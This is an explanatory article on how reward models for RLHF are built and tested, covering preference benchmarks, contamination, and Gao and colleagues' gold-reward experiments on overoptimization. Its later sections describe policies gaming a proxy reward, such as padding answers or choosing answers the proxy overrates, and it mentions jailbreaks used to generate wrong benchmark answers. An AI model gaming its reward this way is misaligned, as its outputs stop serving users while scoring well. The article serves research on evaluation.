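# Frozen preference labels and fixed gold rewards in the evaluation of reward models

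## What a reward model is and how it is tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Its developers train it on records of people choosing between two answers, with the aim of giving the preferred answer the higher score. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods used to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF relies on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two. A training algorithm then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

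*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the language model against the reward model. In practice, developers repeat these steps several times. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places RLHF within a longer process called post-training, where it handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Reward models are also used outside RLHF, for example to filter training data or to choose among several answers when a language model is in use (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

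In all these uses, mistakes in the score lead to mistakes in what the user reads, so developers want to test a reward model before relying on it.

### From a choice to a score

In a prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give the next day. One answer bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer, calling the stress a normal reaction before suggesting one quick run-through and saying it is fine to rest. Neither answer contains an error, so the choice between them is a matter of taste.

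When an annotator picks the warm answer, the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. This record is a preference label. It usually doesn't show whether the annotator preferred the warm answer strongly or slightly. Some interfaces collect this on a graded scale, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the choice. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3, after the gains shrank. The basic record also doesn't include who judged or when. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, since annotators judge under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

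To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and fit it with a small extra layer that outputs one number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general treatment of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

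$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the half-trained reward model scores the warm answer 1.8 and the blunt answer 0.6. The difference is 1.2, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%, that the annotator will pick the warm answer. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing a penalty, the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. The penalty is 0.26 if the annotator picked the warm answer and 1.46 if they picked the blunt one. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator didn't pick, so it is more than three times as strong when they picked the blunt answer (0.77 versus 0.23). Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle at the values that best fit the annotators' choices.

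The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.8 and 10.6 would give the same 77%, so a score of 1.8 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators test accuracy on comparisons the model has not seen, calibration (whether the higher-scored response is preferred in about 77% of the pairs that get a 77%) and the behaviour of the systems that use the scores. It says they should not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

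The formula also doesn't show where the 77% comes from. Every annotator might pick the warm answer about three times in four, or 77% of annotators might firmly like warmth while the rest firmly dislike it. One number per answer cannot separate these cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the model "deliberately minimal" for this sort of reason. The model is useful because it yields a simple training objective, but it leaves out many sources of variation in preference. Casper and colleagues state the underlying assumption in their formal account of RLHF, which starts from a human whose desires are consistent with some reward function. They add that the account fails to match reality in several ways.

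### From a score to a better answer

The language model that produces the answers is called the policy. A reward model can steer it by selection or by training.

Selection usually means best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, and all the extra computation happens when the policy is used.

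The best-known algorithm for training the policy's weights is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then adjusts the weights to make answers that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. This repeats over many batches. If the reward model gives higher scores to warm replies to anxious users, the policy gradually produces more of them, including on prompts for which no annotator gave a preference.

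Both methods move the policy's output away from that of the original policy, and researchers measure that movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the new policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the policy has only two possible replies to the presentation prompt, warm and blunt, each with a probability of one half. If training shifts this to 90% warm and 10% blunt, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Researchers often plot results against the square root of the divergence, written d, which is about 0.61 in this example.

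For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy can be calculated without estimation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. In PPO training, developers commonly keep a frozen copy of the starting policy and subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's divergence from that copy. PPO typically uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n does, so equal divergence does not mean an equal amount of optimization when the methods differ.

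The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Its scores stand in for annotators' judgments, and those judgments, made in a controlled setting, stand in for what users want. A proxy can be good enough to learn from and still fail under heavy optimization. If warm replies in the training data also tended to be long, the reward model may have learned to score longer replies higher, in which case heavy optimization will lead the policy to pad its answers. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so far that the true reward levels off or falls.

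Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert points out. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy's reward, but that reward no longer tracks the goal. His book reproduces a 2022 demonstration in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the policy's answers also scored increasingly well on the other reward model. Beyond that point, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

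### Two ways to test

The more common test measures accuracy on a frozen label set, a set of preference labels collected once and reused unchanged for every later reward model. The reward model scores both answers in each stored pair without access to the label. If the chosen answer gets the higher score, the pair counts as a win, and accuracy is the share of wins. Guessing gives 50% when there are two answers to a prompt, and 25% when there are four and only one is right. The size of the gap between scores does not affect accuracy, so a reward model that puts the chosen answer ahead by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 5. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench as the first toolkit for evaluating reward models. RewardBench works this way, as do most of its successors.

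Disagreement among annotators can put a perfect score out of reach on such a test, even when the labels are new. If 77 annotators in 100 would pick the warm answer and the set stores the pick of one annotator chosen at random, a reward model that always picks the majority's choice will be right on such pairs about 77% of the time, and no reward model can do better on average. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for some older preference sets at 60 to 70% because of this disagreement.

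The other test examines what happens when a policy is optimized against the reward model. Experimenters choose one reward model, usually a large one, and treat its scores as the truth. This gold reward model replaces the human annotators and labels pairs of answers, which the experimenters use to train a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimize a policy against the proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and score the policy's answers with the gold reward model at each stage. They plot the gold score against KL divergence. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues that made the design well known, the gold score rises at first and later declines. An accuracy test cannot produce such a curve because it only uses answers collected beforehand, while optimization finds new answers that the proxy overrates.

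### Why both tests hold the truth fixed

The most obvious reason to use a gold reward model or frozen labels is the cost of collecting new human labels. Gao and colleagues name this cost as a major obstacle to studying overoptimization, since the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. By rough arithmetic, it takes around 2,500 independent labels to distinguish, with ordinary statistical confidence, a policy that wins 52% of its comparisons from one that wins 50%, and that gives only one point on one curve. A gold reward model can score any answer for the price of running it, including strange answers from late in training that no annotator has seen. With a frozen label set, the organizers pay for the labels once, and every later test is nearly free.

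Stored labels and gold reward models also make experiments easier to repeat. The labels and scores do not vary between runs, so another laboratory can rerun an experiment and expect the same result, apart from randomness in its own training. A panel of people asked the same question twice will give slightly different answers, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Fixed labels also make it easier to compare models. Lambert and colleagues ran more than 80 reward models through RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 on its successor. If a new panel had labeled the pairs for each model, a two-point gap between a reward model from spring and one from autumn might have come from differences between the panels. When every model is scored against the same labels, the gap has to come from the models or from chance in which pairs the set contains.

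There are good reasons to keep the labels or the gold reward fixed, but doing so assumes that whichever answer counted as better when the annotator chose, or when the gold reward model finished training, still counts as better on the day of the test. The score in the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it does not account for the date or for other systems the judge has used in the meantime. Three questions about these tests therefore need separate answers.

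The test may fail to predict results even if preferences never change and its labels stay right. If everybody still prefers the warm answer, a reward model could get this pair and thousands like it right, and still be a poor guide for a policy whose answers look nothing like the stored ones.

Suppose that the same annotator, after a year of assistants that open every reply with sympathy, would now pick the blunt answer, so the label is outdated. A reward model that matches the annotator's new preference is then marked wrong on this pair, while one trained on the old data is marked right. A gold reward model from the earlier year would likewise give a policy lower scores as its replies became blunter.

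The models being tested may have helped produce the preference data. A language model probably wrote the two answers, and another may have judged them in place of a human annotator. If either is related to a model being tested, that model may have an advantage unrelated to quality. Models can also influence the labels through human annotators, for example when an annotator prefers warm replies because of months spent using an assistant that writes them.

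## How a preference benchmark fixes its labels

Whether a frozen label can become outdated depends on how the benchmark's makers chose it. They may have run a program to check the answers, applied a rule about what an assistant should refuse, or recorded one person's vote. Most benchmarks average over labels of different origins, so a single accuracy figure can combine results on arithmetic questions with results on etiquette questions.

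RewardBench 2 is a useful main example because Malik and colleagues documented how labels are set in each of its six domains. It has 1,865 prompts, and in five of the domains a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four.

### Choosing the prompts

The easiest source of prompts is an existing test. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) took most of its 2,985 prompts from tests that developers already ran on language models, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench for chat and HumanEvalPack for code. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) drew on several of the same tests. The drawback is that these prompts were already in circulation, so some may be in training data.

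For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no reward model had seen. About 70% are unreleased queries from WildChat, which collects chatbot conversations from consenting users. Classifiers rated the queries and sorted them by topic, and the researchers narrowed about 3,000 candidates to the final set by hand. They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap. The remaining prompts are the safety questions, which they adapted from an earlier dataset, CoCoNot, and a small domain called Ties, which they wrote themselves.

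Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also used WildChat for *RMB*, but took conversations that were already public. They sorted more than 3,000 prompts into 49 scenarios, reasoning that people want different things in different situations, such as brevity in a summary but not necessarily in a story.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two halves. One half uses prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The other half uses prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, whose answers a program can check.

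### Producing better and worse answers

The simplest way to get a good answer and a bad one is to ask a strong model and a weak model. One RewardBench subset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Another pairs answers rated 10 on MT-Bench with answers rated 1. People then verified the pairs.

RM-Bench objects that a reward model can pass such a test by recognizing the strong model's style. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most of its pairs. For chat prompts, Liu and colleagues first collected a correct answer and then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to insert a factual error. In one example, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model they tested gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong answer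 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

Malik and colleagues used answers from 20 models, along with some written by humans, and their method varied by domain. In the Focus domain, a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and an answer to the rewritten prompt becomes a wrong answer to the original. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers discuss its environmental effects, its effect on international relations and changes in American public opinion. In Factuality, some wrong answers contain mistakes that models made unprompted, and others come from models told to insert subtle errors. The unprompted mistakes were harder for reward models to catch. PPE's correctness half uses only unprompted mistakes. Four models answered each of their prompts 32 times, and some of the 32 answers were wrong.

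### Deciding the winner

In RewardBench 2, the evidence behind a label depends on the domain.

| Domain | Prompts | What settles the label | Could a change in taste or norms reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint | No |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote over many model answers, then a manual check of every item | No |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree, with spot checks | No, but the facts may change |
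| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | Very unlikely |
| Ties | 102 | The authors list and check right and wrong answers | Unlikely |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies rubrics, then a manual check of every item | Yes |

A typical constraint in precise instruction following is "Answer without the letter u". A program can search for the letter, and it will get the same result in ten years. The label still depends on a judgement that keeping to the constraint matters more than anything else about the answer. Malik and colleagues addressed this problem by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that their general quality would be similar. They also dropped constraints that tended to ruin the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

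For Math, several models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the reference. A small language model then graded each answer against that reference. The authors also checked every item by hand, because even the best models they used made mistakes in this task. A label could still be wrong, but it would have been wrong from the start, because changes in taste don't affect whether a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° is obtuse.

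Factuality labels come from two language models. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four. The benchmark excludes the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. This step would not catch an error that both models made. The labels can also go out of date when facts change, even if readers still want the same thing, an accurate answer. For example, one prompt asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and a rule change could make the stored winner inaccurate.

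No judge decided the individual labels in Focus. The authors checked the method of construction rather than each item, so a few answers labeled wrong may still serve the user well. But changing tastes would reverse many of these labels only if people began to prefer answers to questions they had not asked.

Safety labels are different because they depend on norms that can change. One prompt asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen answer refuses and mentions the risk of infection, while the three rejected answers give instructions. A reader could reasonably think that an adult who is going to build one anyway is better off with good instructions and a warning about sterile needles. If that view became the norm, the label would be outdated even though the answers had not changed. The manual check would not prevent this, because it only confirms that the label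 fits the rubric in use at the time.

Malik and colleagues left four of CoCoNot's categories out of their benchmark, including subjective matters and requests that treat the model as human, because of "ever-evolving debates" about how models should behave. This makes the remaining labels more durable, but it removes the prompts on which a change of norms would be easiest to detect. Most recent models already refused the remaining prompts in the way CoCoNot recommends, so to get enough wrong answers, Malik and colleagues had to add models with few safeguards and use system prompts to jailbreak the others.

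The other benchmarks mix preference and fact in different proportions. Nearly half the prompts in the first RewardBench come from its Reasoning section, where 984 pairs set correct code against code with a bug, and 447 set a reference solution to a mathematics problem against a model's failed attempt. These labels don't depend on taste. The labels on its 740 safety pairs depend on norms, including those for 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, where the label favours answering over refusing. The labels on its 358 chat pairs depend on judgements of quality, though many pairs, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, are so unequal that taste would have to change a great deal to reverse the label.

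Most labels in RM-Bench rest on checkable facts. Unit tests determine the code labels, known answers determine the mathematics labels, and human annotators confirmed that each chat pair contained one accurate and one inaccurate answer. Only the safety labels rest on rules about refusal. To separate accuracy from style, RM-Bench includes three versions of each right and wrong answer, all generated by GPT-4o (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), and compares every right version with every wrong one. If readers tired of long, formatted answers, both right and wrong answers in that style would lose appeal, and the accurate answer would keep its label.

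All of RMB's labels are preferences generated by GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the model listed five features of a good answer and then scored each candidate on a five-point scale. A difference in score between two candidates became a label. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge a sample of 200 pairs, and the human choices matched the labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. About a quarter of the human choices therefore disagreed with the labels when the benchmark was new. Anyone who repeats the comparison later would have to subtract this initial disagreement before attributing the rest to changed preferences.

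PPE separates the two kinds of label most cleanly. Its preference half contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models, in more than 121 languages. Each vote records what one visitor liked on one day, without a rubric, so a change in taste would affect these labels most. In the correctness half, a program checks every answer. To turn the result into a preference label, Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Every benchmark built on facts needs some version of this assumption. It seems safe for code that has to run, but less safe for a chat answer whose only mistake is a detail the reader doesn't care about.

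### From labels to a score

Benchmark makers usually discard some items before scoring, which affects what accuracy means. In PPE's correctness half, Frick and colleagues drop a prompt if a model got all 32 answers right or all 32 wrong, and in most cases also if fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. Zhou and colleagues exclude pairs whose scores differ by 2.5 points or more, because those would be too easy. Of the 519 chat prompts that entered RM-Bench's pipeline, fewer than 200 passed the human annotators' check. An accuracy of 80% on such a set does not mean the reward model would be right about four in five ordinary comparisons. When Malik and colleagues remove the factual questions on which two judges disagree, they also remove the cases where a label was most likely to be contested later.

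In five of RewardBench 2's domains, a reward model gets credit for a prompt only if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a test on pairs, which leaves more room between a strong reward model's score and chance.

Ties needs its own rule because its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.8 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.0 passes both parts. If it gave red 8.0 instead, it would still rank the answers correctly, but it would fail the second part because the gap between red and green (5.2) would be larger than the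 gap between green and brown (1.8). A policy trained on those scores would learn to say red every time. The list of right answers is close to a matter of fact, but the second part also relies on a judgement that it shouldn't matter much which colour the model names.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so one prompt in Ties moves the total nearly five times as much as one in Focus. Safety supplies 24% of the prompts but a sixth of the score, so completely reversing its labels could change the total by at most about 17 points. In the first RewardBench, Safety and Chat each make up a quarter of the average over the four main sections.

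Lambert and colleagues originally included a fifth component, drawn from older collections of human preferences and given half weight. ArmoRM, the top model in their paper, scored 89.0 overall but only 74.3 on the older collections. Later papers omit this component, which raises ArmoRM's overall score to 90.8 with the same model and labels. Comparisons across years have to account for the omission.

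### How a frozen set wears out

A benchmark can also stop being informative even if all its labels remain correct. Developers train on similar data and choose whichever version scores best, so scores eventually approach the maximum. This effect, called wear here, would happen even if preferences never changed.

Reward models were close to the maximum score on RewardBench within about a year and a half of its release. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that their own tests gave 96.4 for their reward model with 8 billion parameters and 97.8 for an experimental version of it. At that level, a leading reward model falls short of a perfect score by a few dozen pairs.

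Some reward models may score higher on RewardBench than people would. When Zhou and colleagues tested RMB's labels, they also had annotators judge pairs from RewardBench. The annotators agreed with its labels 74.8% of the time on helpfulness, 89.1% on harmlessness and 72.4% in the Chat Hard section, where a 2024 reward model from the Skywork team had already reached 91.4%. The annotators may have been misled, since most Chat Hard pairs are designed to fool a judge. Reward models may also have learned conventions in the labels that new judges don't share. The sample was small and doesn't settle which explanation is right.

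The most direct reason a benchmark becomes less useful over time is contamination, the use of evaluation data in training, intentional or not. Developers look for it by searching the training and evaluation data for matching sequences of words. Lambert notes that contamination can happen through ordinary web scraping and lists WildChat among the training datasets whose prompts overlap with safety evaluations.

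Overlap between training data and RewardBench is well documented. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) searched for RewardBench prompts that shared a run of roughly seven words or more with training prompts. They found 800 such prompts, or 27% of the benchmark, in Preference 700K, a popular collection of preference data. They found 381 in Nectar, another collection, and 673 in the first version of their own dataset. Much of the overlap in their dataset came from prompts generated by Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. RewardBench's maintainers suspect that Llama had seen the benchmark prompts in its own training and reproduced them, which would mean that the prompts reached a reward model's training data without anybody copying them.

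The overlap's effect on scores is less clear. When the Skywork team removed the main block of matching prompts and retrained, the smaller of their two reward models rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger from 93.8 to 94.3. If memorized items had been raising the scores, the scores should have fallen. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs carried preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. This can happen because the search matches only prompts, so a matching training pair can have different answers and a label that favours another quality. The evidence therefore shows that widely used training data contained benchmark prompts, but not that this inflated any model's score.

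A benchmark can wear out even if none of its test data leaks into training. Suppose a developer trains fifty equally good reward models and keeps the one with the best accuracy on 3,000 pairs. At around 95% accuracy, chance alone moves each score by about 0.4 points, so the best of the fifty will score nearly a point too high if their errors are independent. Something similar can happen across a field when everyone consults the same leaderboard and copies how the top models were trained. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench were built, directly or indirectly, on the same reward model or trained on very similar data. They also found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently come with better scores on newer benchmarks. A year earlier, the Skywork team had raised a model's RewardBench score to 96.8 by filtering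 its data further, but did not release the model, partly because it could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting.

Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The two sets of scores were also less closely correlated for other developers' models than for the team's own, and the team suggested this may indicate "metric capture" to version 1, meaning that developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark. Some individual results fit that explanation. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0 on the first benchmark and 72.5 on the second, while Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B scored lower on the first (93.9) and higher on the second (76.7). The difference in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team's own models include some trained on deliberately reversed labels. Those models score badly on everything, and a wide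 spread of quality raises a correlation by itself.

The 20-point drop doesn't measure wear directly either, because the second benchmark is harder by design. The larger Skywork model fell from 94.3 on the first benchmark to 75.3 on the second. If a model wins 94.3% of its pairs, it would beat three wrong answers at once only about 84% of the time, assuming the three comparisons were independent and no harder than before. The new domains also affect the average. The Skywork model scored 37.5 on precise instruction following, and without that domain its average on RewardBench 2 would be 82.9.

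Preference drift is a poor explanation for the drop. If norms had shifted between the two benchmarks, scores should have fallen most in Safety, where labels depend most on norms. But the same Skywork model's safety score rose from 93.0 on the first benchmark to 96.9 on the second, despite the harder format. The comparison is imperfect because the second benchmark leaves out the most disputed categories, but the largest losses are in domains where a program or a fact determines the label.

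Scores on RewardBench 2 have also started to rise. The released Skywork model, which scored 96.4 on the old benchmark, scored 84.1 on the new one according to both its developers and Malik and colleagues. The developers report 86.5 for the experimental version. Metric capture is less likely to explain this rise, at least for the early stages of the work, because the team ran its first experiments before RewardBench 2 came out. It will become a more likely explanation as developers use the new benchmark to choose between models.

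Replacing the pairs is the obvious remedy for wear, and PPE's developers note that they can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time. They expect a new set to reduce leakage and reflect any changes in what people prefer. But a new collection changes the prompts, models and voters together, so a reward model's lower score on it could come from either wear or drift in preferences. Isolating wear would require the same kind of judge to label new pairs, while isolating drift would require today's judges to relabel the old ones.

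## How a gold reward model stands in for human judges

A team at OpenAI measured overoptimization with paid human labelers in 2020. Two years later, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead, which saves the cost of human judgments. Later experiments have copied their design.

### Overoptimization as people judged it

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers chose the better of two summaries, and the team fitted a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to about 47,000 of these choices. The team then used PPO to train policies against that reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. To find out whether the summaries had really improved, the team had labelers compare them with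 those the posts' authors had written.

Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization against the reward model. With more optimization, their approval fell further behind what the reward model predicted. Eventually its scores became anti-correlated with their choices, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. One of the optimized policies was 250 nats from the starting model, while the policies behind the paper's main results were only 14 and 18 nats away.

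Simpler measures fail in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with n up to 2,048, picking summaries either with a reward model or with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

Drawing these curves from human judgments was laborious, and the judgments were noisy. The training labels alone took thousands of hours, and two labelers agreed on only 72% of them. Agreement was about 71% when both summaries came from the larger model before optimization and about 60% (plus or minus six points) when both came from the optimized version. Pairs that labelers disagree on give little information, so an experimenter may need more labels to tell whether quality has begun to fall.

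### Putting a model in the judges' place

One experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) replaced human judges with a "mock labeler", a model trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. Gao and colleagues later built a whole measuring system on this idea.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 with human feedback. The model was trained on human preferences, but no people judge outputs in the experiment.

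A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as the winner. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the team held out 10% to check the proxies. The labels contain no noise, so an answer that the gold model scores only slightly higher wins every time, whereas a panel of people would split. The team also tried drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, which is closer to how people behave, but the results were noisier.

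The team trained the proxy reward models, which range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. It left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance. The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. The usual reason, given in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and a small proxy of a large gold model reproduces that shortfall.

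The gold model's scores do not influence the optimization that follows. Before plotting, the team shifts the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and rescales the gold scores to a variance of one.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The proxy score rose while the gold score fell, which is the failure the experiment is designed to detect. But from 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole that lets water through and damages passing vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would say the sponge is the right answer, but in this experiment the pothole counts as better because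 its gold score is higher. Results for single prompts are erratic, as the authors point out, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that a short formula with two coefficients describes the average gold score R for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

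and for reinforcement learning with PPO,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method, so an α from one formula cannot be used in the other.

For best-of-n, d depends only on n. Suppose an answer beats a fraction u of the starting policy's answers on the proxy score. Choosing the best of n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as in a single draw, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

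The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
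| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few answers. With these coefficients, overoptimizing by best-of-n mainly wastes computation, because any number of samples from 100 to 60,000 gives a gold score within 0.1 of the peak. The score returns to zero only at d = 5, which no one could reach by sampling.

PPO can go much further. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, also invented, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at a gold score of 1.48 when d = 7.4, or about 55 nats. The score falls back to zero at d = 20, or about 400 nats, which a long training run without a penalty might reach. The formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues fixed this by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but that version predicted the later part of the curve much worse.

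Many formulas with two free coefficients can fit a single hump, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for this one. But the team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the new gold scores followed the predicted curve. For PPO, the team fitted the formula to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest. This is a weaker test because the team already had those results when it chose the formula. The proxy scores keep rising, roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula fitted them well.

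### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In the best-of-n formula, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so the team could estimate the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. In the PPO formula, α barely depended on size, and the improvement came from β, which fell as proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore let training continue for longer before the gold score dropped, but made little difference to early gains.

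Proxies of every size also improved with more comparisons, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, they were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the error measure on held-out pairs from 0.686 to 0.684, where pure guessing gives 0.693. Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend as they did for proxy size, so the study has no formula for the value of extra labels.

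The size of the policy mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The team compared only these two sizes.

Developers use a KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimization. Surprisingly, in these experiments the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. It made the policy settle earlier, which had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other runs.

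Both the rise and the fall in gold score take more KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had seen part of this with human labelers, who rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good when their average reward was the same, even though the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. When gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods' curves look much more alike, though PPO reaches a higher peak.

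### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using the four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then partly picks for a lucky error. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected gold score of an answer is its proxy score multiplied by

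$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2. A third of the apparent gain is error, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average, so this noise can't make the gold score curve turn down. The authors therefore connect the noise with α and use the difference between the proxy's slope and α to measure how much of it there is.

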